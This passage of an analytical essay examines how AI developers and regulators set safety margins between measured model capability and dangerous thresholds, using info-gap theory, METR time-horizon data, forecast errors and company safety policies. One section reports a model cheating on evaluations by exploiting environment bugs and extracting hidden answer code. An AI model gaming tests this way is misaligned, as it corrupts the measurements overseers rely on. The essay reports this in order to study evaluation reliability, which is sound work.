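| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 65% | 38% |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 42% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 1.6% |

When the developer's estimate is right on average, and the two errors vary in the proportions it assumed, the plan with the larger radius (plan A) fails less often. When growth is much faster than estimated, averaging 0.45 doublings a month, and the test understates the model's capability by half a doubling, plan A fails in 65% of cases and plan B in 38%. If the test is badly wrong but growth is as expected, plan A again fails less often. In the last row, the estimate is right on average, but plan A fails more often because growth varies more than the developer's scales allowed for.

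Ben-Haim himself concludes in an appendix that, in general, the more robust plan is not necessarily the more likely to succeed. The sets he uses to calculate radii always fit inside one another, but the sets of values that the plans can withstand need not. Each plan may succeed in some cases where the other fails, and which plan is more likely to succeed then depends on how probable those cases are.

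Sniedovich made the same point more combatively in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 10* (2009). Ben-Haim and three co-authors had suggested that doctors could use info-gap robustness to choose a threshold for diagnosing diabetes, and that this would maximise the probability of an acceptably small risk of error. Sniedovich answered with what he called a "Reality Check Theorem". If there are any cases in which the less robust plan succeeds and the more robust one fails, some distribution puts all its probability on those cases. Under that distribution, the less robust plan is certain to succeed and the more robust one is certain to fail. For the developer, this would happen if the test error were exactly 0.5 and growth exactly 0.45.

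That proof refutes any claim that a larger radius always means a better chance. It doesn't show how often the two disagree, since a distribution chosen to defeat a plan may be far-fetched. With the more ordinary bell curves in the table, radius and chance disagree in two of the four rows, though those rows are only examples. Sniedovich adds that the diabetes model was simple and could easily have been checked by simulation.

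Lior Davidovitch studied the question in a 2009 doctoral thesis at Ben-Haim's university. Sniedovich quotes a passage in which Davidovitch expects strong proxy theorems to be "very rare" when the uncertainty has several dimensions. Ben-Haim cites the thesis as finding that such theorems need very strict conditions, but maintains that these conditions still cover many important decisions.

### Combining several unknowns into one

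Ben-Haim's main argument for this is that people can often combine several unknowns into a single number. In one of his examples, a central bank chooses an interest rate to limit inflation, but doesn't know how strongly the public's expectations of inflation and output will respond to its targets. Both unknowns affect inflation only through one combined term, which doesn't depend on the interest rate, so the bank can treat that term as its only unknown.

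When an AI developer compares plans with the same review date, a plan with a larger robustness radius is at least as likely to be safe. If the review comes after six months, for example, the test error x and the growth rate g matter only through the total x + 6g. A four-doubling margin is then more robust than a three-doubling margin and at least as likely to be enough, though it is obvious without a theorem that a wider margin is safer.

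The method doesn't help the developer choose between plans A and B. Plan A depends on x + 6g and plan B on x + 3g, so the combined unknown differs between the plans and the developer can't use Proposition 2. It can still try Proposition 1. The developer can verify from its own model that the comparison of the sets favours plan A. But coherence also requires plan A to have the greater chance of success, so the developer would have to show that x + 6g ≤ 3 is more probable than x + 3g ≤ 2, which is what it was hoping to learn by calculating the radii.

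### Whether coherence is a claim about likelihood

A developer that relies on coherence is usually adding information to a likelihood-free description of growth. The definition of coherence for forecasts compares how likely two outcomes are, and the general definition compares two probabilities of success. A likelihood-free description makes no such comparisons. Hayes and colleagues made a similar complaint about info-gap users who bring in plausibility.

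Sniedovich goes further in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 28* (2011), arguing that the "chance" of success has no meaning in a likelihood-free model until someone defines it. Suppose a number lies somewhere between 0 and 10, and the best guess is 3. That description doesn't determine the chance that the number is between 3 and 6. This is a good objection to reading a probability directly off a radius. It is weaker against the proxy theorems, because Ben-Haim assumes that a distribution exists but is unknown. When there is one unknown and its distribution doesn't depend on the plan, he needs no further information about likelihoods, because the result is the same for every such distribution.

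Ben-Haim defends coherence as a weak requirement that needs only a little "informational overlap" between the sets and the distribution. The two-plan example partly supports him. If the developer uses ellipses instead of rectangles for its sets, plan A has a radius of 1.44 and plan B has a radius of 1.24. If its estimate is also right on average and its scales have the right proportions, each radius is proportional to the plan's distance from failure in standard deviations. When the standard deviations of x and g are 0.5 and 0.025, plan A fails 0.2% of the time and plan B 0.7%. If both standard deviations are twice as large, the rates rise to 7.5% and 11%, but plan A is still better. The developer can therefore rank the plans correctly without knowing how large its errors usually are.

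Coherence assumes much less than a full probability distribution, so it is easier to defend, but it is still a claim about likelihood and needs evidence. The developer must know that its estimate is right on average, or at least not wrong in a way that changes the ranking. Severe uncertainty includes having a poor estimate, so this is what the developer is least likely to know.

Ben-Haim proposes that someone could arrive at coherent sets by trial and error, without knowing the distribution. Animals, firms or investors whose sets happen to be coherent will survive more often, so they may come to use good sets without understanding why. This is plausible for an animal species that forages every day over many generations, but it offers little to a developer that makes two such decisions a year, about models that keep changing, where one failure might be irreversible. The working paper also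 concedes that its conditions "need not obtain in practice".

### What evidence about AI growth would help

The most useful evidence for a forecaster is which direction the estimate is wrong in. Ben-Haim shows that if growth can't be lower than the estimate, but any higher value is possible, then sets that extend only upward are coherent with the distribution. The bottom edge of the acceptable band lies among values that can't occur, so raising the forecast a little excludes no possible outcome. A developer might argue that growth can't be lower than its estimate if it had already installed much more computing power than past trends assume. It would also have to show that its training methods weren't about to become less effective.

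Evidence that growth *usually* exceeds forecasts is not enough to show that a larger radius means a better chance of success. Suppose 80% of past forecasts were too low, by up to 0.4 doublings, and 20% were too high, by up to a full doubling, with errors spread evenly over each range. A developer that can accept an error of half a doubling might use sets that extend only upward and raise its forecast by 0.1 doublings. Its radius would grow from 0.5 to 0.6, but its chance of success would fall from 90% to 88%. The forecasts that were too low were already close enough, so raising them all only added failures among those that were too high.

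The developer should therefore record both the size and the direction of its forecasting errors. In this example, it needs to know whether growth exceeds the forecast by about half a doubling more often than it falls short by that much. With a test every six months, it would have only eight results after four years. If its errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, all eight forecasts would be too low only once in 256 times. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a single lasting acceleration could make every forecast too low.

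To choose between plans A and B, a developer who knows the direction of error still needs evidence about whether fast growth or a large test error is the bigger problem.

With the bell curves used above and a test that is accurate on average, if growth varies little (a standard deviation of 0.025), plan A has the better chance of safety when capability takes longer than about 3.1 months to double on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that threshold rises to about 6.2 months. The published doubling times fall on both sides of each threshold. At Faisal's figure of 3.6 months, the better plan depends on how steady growth is, so the developer would need to measure how much growth varies from one period to the next.

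## How far AI capability estimates have been off

A developer that can't assign probabilities to its errors can still look up how far off past estimates of AI capability have been. An eightfold margin, or three doublings, is generous if those estimates were usually off by half a doubling, but it gives little protection if they were often off by four or five doublings.

Errors of measurement call for better tests and errors of growth for more frequent reviews, so it helps to count them separately.

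### Reanalysing the same test results

In a March note, METR (2026) described a mistake it had just fixed in how it fits the curves used to estimate time horizons. The procedure penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat. For the strongest models, which still pass many of the longest tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so METR had been overstating their horizons. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

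METR then tried eleven other curves on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 that had the longest horizon at the time. The estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, which had lengthened the estimate.

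The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it relies on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks probably take less time than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

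| Change to the analysis | Largest effect on a recent model's 50% horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | −20% | −0.3 |
| Fitting another reasonable curve | −35% | −0.6 |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | −40% | −0.7 |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | −60% | −1.3 |

The last figure is the highest value METR couldn't rule out. Its best guess for Opus 4.6 was between 25% and 40%. These changes partly overlap. When METR both left out the public tasks and corrected for noise, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 1.2 doublings.

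All four changes lower the horizon, so if METR's analysis is the only thing wrong, a developer worried about its safeguards has a larger safety margin than it thinks.

### Changing the tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. When it enlarged its task suite in January, it remeasured some of the same models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 (0.6 doublings), and its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 (1.2 halvings).

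Errors in measuring individual models can distort the estimated rate of progress. METR's revised estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which made progress look faster. Its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 days.

Even the unit of measurement, the time a task takes people, is a little unreliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

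Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line, so doublings are still a fair unit for a developer whose model has a 40-hour horizon. But they may exaggerate how fast AI improved in 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, has a horizon of about five minutes on METR's enlarged suite, so its successors passed through the easier range on their way to a one-hour horizon.

### Counting an attempt that cheats

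In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates of its capabilities. Using the same software as in earlier tests, METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

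METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks and raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours.

The highest answer is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.58 doublings. The earlier calculations of full cover took their largest test error from this gap. The gap is about one and a half times the size of an eightfold margin, which is three doublings.

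METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgment was reasonable, but it used the trend to interpret the measurement. A developer that did the same could miss a sudden jump in capabilities by dismissing a surprisingly high measurement as an artefact.

How to count cheating depends on the danger being assessed. If the developer wants to know whether a model could carry out a long research project as instructed, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. But if the developer's safeguards include a sealed test environment, a model that gets around the rules has shown the ability those safeguards must withstand, and scoring the attempt as zero would hide that. The developer should decide how to count such attempts before seeing the results.

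### Changing the software around the model

OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness. A harness is software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The same model scored 62.7% on the neutral harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

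These percentages can't be converted into doublings of a time horizon, but the difference is large. The model missed 37.3% of the test with one harness and 0.1% with the other. The neutral harness is better for comparing companies, but to set a safety margin, the developer needs the score with the best harness a user or thief could give the model.

METR made a smaller comparison on its own tasks, running five models in both its old testing software and its new one. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6.0 in the new, or 0.6 doublings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the new software, by 0.4 doublings. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on its enlarged suite, the differences almost disappeared. But METR was replacing one general-purpose system with another, not trying to get the most out of each model, so these results are weak evidence of what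 a determined attacker could achieve.

### Measuring work outside the test

Some errors run the other way, with tests making AI look more capable than it is in practice. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes for tasks at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively (5.0 and 5.4 doublings).

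Part of the gap has a known cause. METR measures how long a task takes skilled people who are new to it, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would account for 3.3 doublings and leave about two unexplained.

A constant gap between test results and real ability need not harm a safety margin. If a test always overstates real ability 33-fold, and the developer uses the same test to find its capability limit, the factor appears in both L and E and cancels out. But the gap could close without the developer seeing any change in its margin, because a new model might be no better on the test but much better at messy real work.

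Naam argues that the gap is widening instead, because performance on real work has improved more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reports, though, that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In March, they had succeeded on only 23% of tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at that success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least METR's long-run pace. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

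Testers can hardly measure AI capability on work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer worried about a model having good research judgment can't learn much about its safety margin from a time horizon measured on coding tasks.

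### How fast capability has grown

Growth errors depend on how long the developer waits, so the table converts several published rates into doublings over six and twelve months.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 | 4.1 |
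| Faisal on METR's November update | 3.6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Epoch's index, converted | 4.3 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |

A developer that planned with the slowest rate when the fastest was true would underestimate growth by 1.1 doublings after six months and 2.2 after a year. METR's intervals for the top two rows, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, don't overlap, which suggests that growth sped up, although the two estimates share many models.

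The bottom row comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second.

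The growth estimates so far are good evidence for the view that errors in such estimates are bounded. Two organisations using different methods get doubling times of about three and a half to four and a half months, and the index has risen fairly steadily for almost two years. Someone who adopted a four-month doubling time in late 2024 would have needed to revise it very little.

The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR estimates, partly from models the public can't use, that the company's own index was rising 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three of these models between July and October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos,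 and otherwise no change of pace.

Naam partly reconciles the two findings. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, so the best score across all companies could rise steadily while Anthropic's rose faster. If he is right, the acceleration may fade now that Anthropic has caught up. But METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, which could continue.

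Few people predicted the acceleration. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A developer that normally expected 1.5 doublings in six months and allowed for a speed-up of 1.3 would have planned for about two doublings. At twice the normal pace there would be three, which would use up an entire eightfold margin.

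### Testing an eightfold margin on past models

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR puts its time horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. A developer that set an eightfold margin then would have had safeguards adequate for horizons of up to eight hours. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, it would have expected the best model to reach about 185 minutes by early February 2026, still 1.4 doublings below that limit.

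Opus 4.6 came out that month, and METR measured its time horizon at 719 minutes, or almost 12 hours. This was 2.0 doublings above the forecast, and the safeguards would have been inadequate.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 60-minute figure predates METR's March correction and the 719-minute figure came after it. Aigazine reports that the pre-correction estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Measured against that estimate, the forecast was too low by 2.2 doublings.

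The intervals are consistent with very different amounts of growth. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 106 minutes and Opus 4.6 at six hours, capability grew by 1.8 doublings, only slightly more than the 1.6 expected. If they were at 32 minutes and 98 hours, it grew by 7.5. METR measured Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 11 minutes on its private tasks alone, just inside the eight-hour limit. So whether the developer's margin was large enough depends on whether METR includes 34 public tasks. METR thinks the high scores on those tasks are legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

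The developer could have avoided this failure by applying its margin to the forecast, as aircraft designers do. Eight times the forecast of 185 minutes is nearly 25 hours, far above even the uncorrected figure for Opus 4.6.

The developer could also have tested again sooner. The next table assumes that the developer's models keep pace with the best available and that it renews its eightfold margin at each review.

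| Period | Horizon at the start | Horizon at the end | Growth in doublings | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 1 hour | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours (Opus 4.6, uncorrected) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| February to June 2026, cheating marked as failure | 12 hours (corrected) | 11.3 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| The same, cheating attempts left out | 12 hours | 71 hours | 2.6 | 0.4 |
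| The same, cheating counted as success | 12 hours | over 270 hours | over 4.5 | less than −1.5 |

With reviews every six months, the margin would have held through two periods of unusually fast growth, but the uncertainty about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken it. Renewing the margin would also have been hard, because the developer would have had to raise its capability limit from 8 hours to 96 within a year.

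Testing more often would have helped less than the average growth rate suggests, because capability rises in jumps. In November 2025, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2.7 hours and judged it a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. That may well have been right for that model, but Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released the same month, measured 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at 14.5 hours (before the correction). The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.4 doublings, or almost 0.6 a month. The earlier calculation of full cover allowed for at most 0.342 a month, so a developer with a three-month review would have set aside only one doubling for growth. Some of the increase may be measurement error, since METR's intervals for the two models overlap.

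### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Some forecasters expected too little even though they had more information than a single trend line. At the start of 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had forecast more than that in case growth was speeding up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she retracted the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* dates her revision to one month after the prediction.

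By November, METR's estimate for the best models was about 40 hours, or one work week, which was 0.7 doublings above Cotra's median and at her 80th percentile. Her original range was therefore more accurate than she had feared in February, although METR had changed its tasks again since then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did worse with their spring forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and METR added an early version of that model to its public list on 8 May. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, but Naam's benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI's models, 33 times 16 minutes, is already almost nine. (Naam himself thinks this figure greatly overstates what the models can do at work, and METR warns that its suite is unreliable for models as strong as Mythos Preview.)

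Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 fairly convincing, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks it was using then. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Six months later, a model passed eight hours.

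*AI 2027* also forecast faster growth. In a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that the scenario's accelerating curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario had forecast 85% by the end of the month in which they were writing. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If the four-hour reading for Mythos Preview is right, the curve was only some months early. On the speed of AI research, however, Zvi puts METR's November finding several months ahead of the scenario.

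| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, for February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 too low |
| Greenblatt's fast case, for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, for the end of 2025 (80% success) | 4 hours | about 1.2 hours, in February 2026 | 1.8 too high |
| Cotra's median, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours, in November | 0.7 too low |
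| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for the end of 2026 (80% success) | 3.4 hours | 4 hours, in May | at least 0.2 too low |

The errors go in both directions, and none is much larger than two doublings. An eightfold margin on any of these forecasts would have been enough, at least up to the latest measurement. This is the best evidence for a local margin, but there are only five cases, people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed, and all five use METR's scale. A forecast can be accurate on that scale even if the scale doesn't measure what makes a model dangerous.

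### What would show that the errors are bounded

A longer record would help, but it would take a long time to build. Suppose a developer reviews its models every six months and its eightfold margin holds eight times in a row. If each review had the same independent chance of failure, that record would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 31%. To bring that figure below 5%, the developer would need 59 successes in a row, or about 30 years of reviews. Pooling results from several companies would be quicker, but one discovery could speed up progress at all of them, so their results wouldn't be independent.

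The developer would learn more from recording its forecasting errors than from counting its successes, especially if it published each forecast before the test. Whenever it changed the test, it would need to rerun the old models on the new version, so that it didn't mistake the effect of new tasks for a change in capability growth. It would also have to include unreleased models, since capabilities may be growing fastest among them.

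A developer could estimate its measurement error this month by testing one model with two independent sets of tasks, several harnesses, and scoring rules for cheating that it fixed in advance. If every defensible reading fell within one doubling of the others, an eightfold margin (three doublings) would leave two doublings for growth, which would usually have been enough for six months of past growth. If the readings differed by four or five doublings, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer could not rely on an eightfold margin even if it knew the growth rate exactly.

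## Which margins AI developers and regulators now set

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed itself to a numerical margin, aiming for a sixfold buffer between the capability at which its tests would raise an alarm and the capability that worried it. It dropped this figure after thirteen months. Its latest policy has no numerical margin, and neither does the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI.

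### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same capability without any improvement in training methods. The company promised to pause training before a model became too capable for its existing safeguards.

A developer can overshoot a threshold because it can't test continuously. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months in case better tools or fine-tuning had made a model more capable. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level in one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. It would still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern, so training could continue within that margin while the evaluators worked.

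This design largely removes one unknown, the pace of training, because the tests follow compute as well as the calendar, so faster training brings the next test forward. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold compute buffer lasts 9.8 months. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. By this rough conversion, the sixfold buffer was much narrower than an eightfold margin in time horizon.

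Anthropic explained why the buffer had to be larger than four, but it didn't derive the six from past errors in its tests. The buffer was local, because it extended a set distance from a measured capability. Its size was conventional, like an engineer's safety factor, but it wasn't based on a history of failures.

It was also hard to design a test that would set off the alarm a factor of six in compute early. One of Anthropic's planned tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed half the tasks. If attempts were independent, a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the tasks. This rule is cautious, and Anthropic said the 50% threshold was how it created the buffer, but it gave no calculation linking that threshold to a sixfold difference in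 compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

### What replaced the number

Anthropic then replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept this approach, required the company to make a case that a model was "sufficiently below" each threshold. Anthropic's staff also made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round.

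The case had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. Excluding such advances is a weakness, because they are one of the main reasons to have a margin. Anthropic included some headroom for people stealing or modifying a model in the months after testing, but conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

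Anthropic also lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent over thorough testing. The extra three months allow 0.4 more doublings of the time horizon at the seven-month pace and 0.8 at Faisal's 3.6-month pace, so the change improved safety only if it reduced test error by at least that much.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, instead recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training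 make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. It reasons that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. However, it promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

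Anthropic's risk reports may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the information could be about seven months old by then, long enough for 1.9 doublings at Faisal's pace. Anthropic narrows this gap by promising separate analyses of models that are significantly more capable or pose significantly greater risks. But readers can't work out from the policy how far below a threshold a model has to be.

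### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

An alert threshold of this kind is a local margin equal to the growth the developer expects between tests. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a time horizon of 320 hours and the next test is in six months. A developer that expects the time horizon to double every seven months would set the alert at 177 hours, and one that expects it to double every 3.6 months would set it at 101 hours. If the first developer is wrong and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model just below the alert threshold will be 0.8 doublings past the critical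 level by the next test.

Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safeguards before its models reach specific critical levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

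### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

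They must include a safety margin when they apply those criteria. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a margin that is appropriate for the risk and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
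- the safeguards, which people may find ways around

These are close to the developer's three original unknowns: growth, test error and the capability limit. Signatories must account for all of them, but the code gives no numbers and no rule for adding them up. One signatory might allow 1.7 doublings for growth, 1 for test error and 1 for weaker safeguards than expected, for a margin of 3.7 doublings, or 13-fold. Another might allow 0.9 for growth, 0.3 for test error and nothing for safeguards because it trusts them completely, for a margin of 1.2 doublings, or 2.3-fold. Both could call their margins appropriate, and a regulator would have to judge their reasons.

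The mention of past accuracy is the most promising part, because a developer has to record its errors to take past accuracy into account.

### Treating a level as reached unless the developer can rule it out

Companies can also be cautious by applying safeguards without proof that a model needs them, as OpenAI has done several times. Its Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities, each with its own safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level.

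Under Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. The company expected there might be long periods when it couldn't rule out the risk, even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold. It applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before determining whether the model needed them.

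Under this rule, a developer adds safeguards unless it has evidence that a model is not dangerous, instead of waiting for evidence that it is. Nobody chooses a multiple in advance, but the rule still produces a gap between the measured capability and the threshold, and the size of that gap depends on how good the test is.

The table shows how far below a threshold a model must score before the developer can be 95% or 99.9% sure that it really is below, assuming that test errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

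| Standard deviation of the test error | Gap needed to be 95% sure | Gap needed to be 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 0.8 doublings (1.8-fold) | 1.5 doublings (2.9-fold) |
| 1.5 doublings | 2.5 doublings (5.5-fold) | 4.6 doublings (25-fold) |

A developer with a poor test needs a wider gap, and a fixed multiple would not provide one. The developer also has a reason to improve the test, since a better one might show that the safeguards aren't needed yet. But it could save money more easily by lowering its standard of proof, and moving from 99.9% to 95% cuts the gap almost in half. If a policy only requires the company to "rule out" a capability, the company can choose the standard of proof itself.

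Whether a developer can rule out a capability threshold can depend on how it scores cheating. By METR's 95% intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer could rule out a threshold of 320 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, but not if it excluded them.

A strict version of the rule would be global, since the developer would have to exclude every dangerous possibility. In practice, a company excludes only the possibilities it finds credible, so the rule is partly probabilistic even when nobody writes down a probability. The rule also covers only a model's current capability. A developer that can barely rule out that its model has reached a threshold still needs a margin for growth until the next test.

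The different approaches compare as follows.

| Policy | How it sets the margin | Kind of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold buffer in effective compute | Local, with a conventional size |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold unless the company can show it is far enough below | Global in form, limited by judgment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument that the risk is contained | Loosely probabilistic, with no stated probability |
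| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert if a model may reach a critical level before the next test | Local |
| OpenAI, in the cases above | Apply safeguards when it can't rule out a level | Global in form, limited by judgment |
| EU code of practice | An appropriate allowance for three kinds of uncertainty | Left to the developer |

### Where danger begins

A developer using any of these approaches must know what level of capability it is trying to stay below. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set dangerous capability thresholds and compare test results with them. But the thresholds are usually descriptions in words, such as the ability to "significantly help" someone with basic training make a weapon. The developer has to decide which test score matches that description, and can't check by trying out the weapon.

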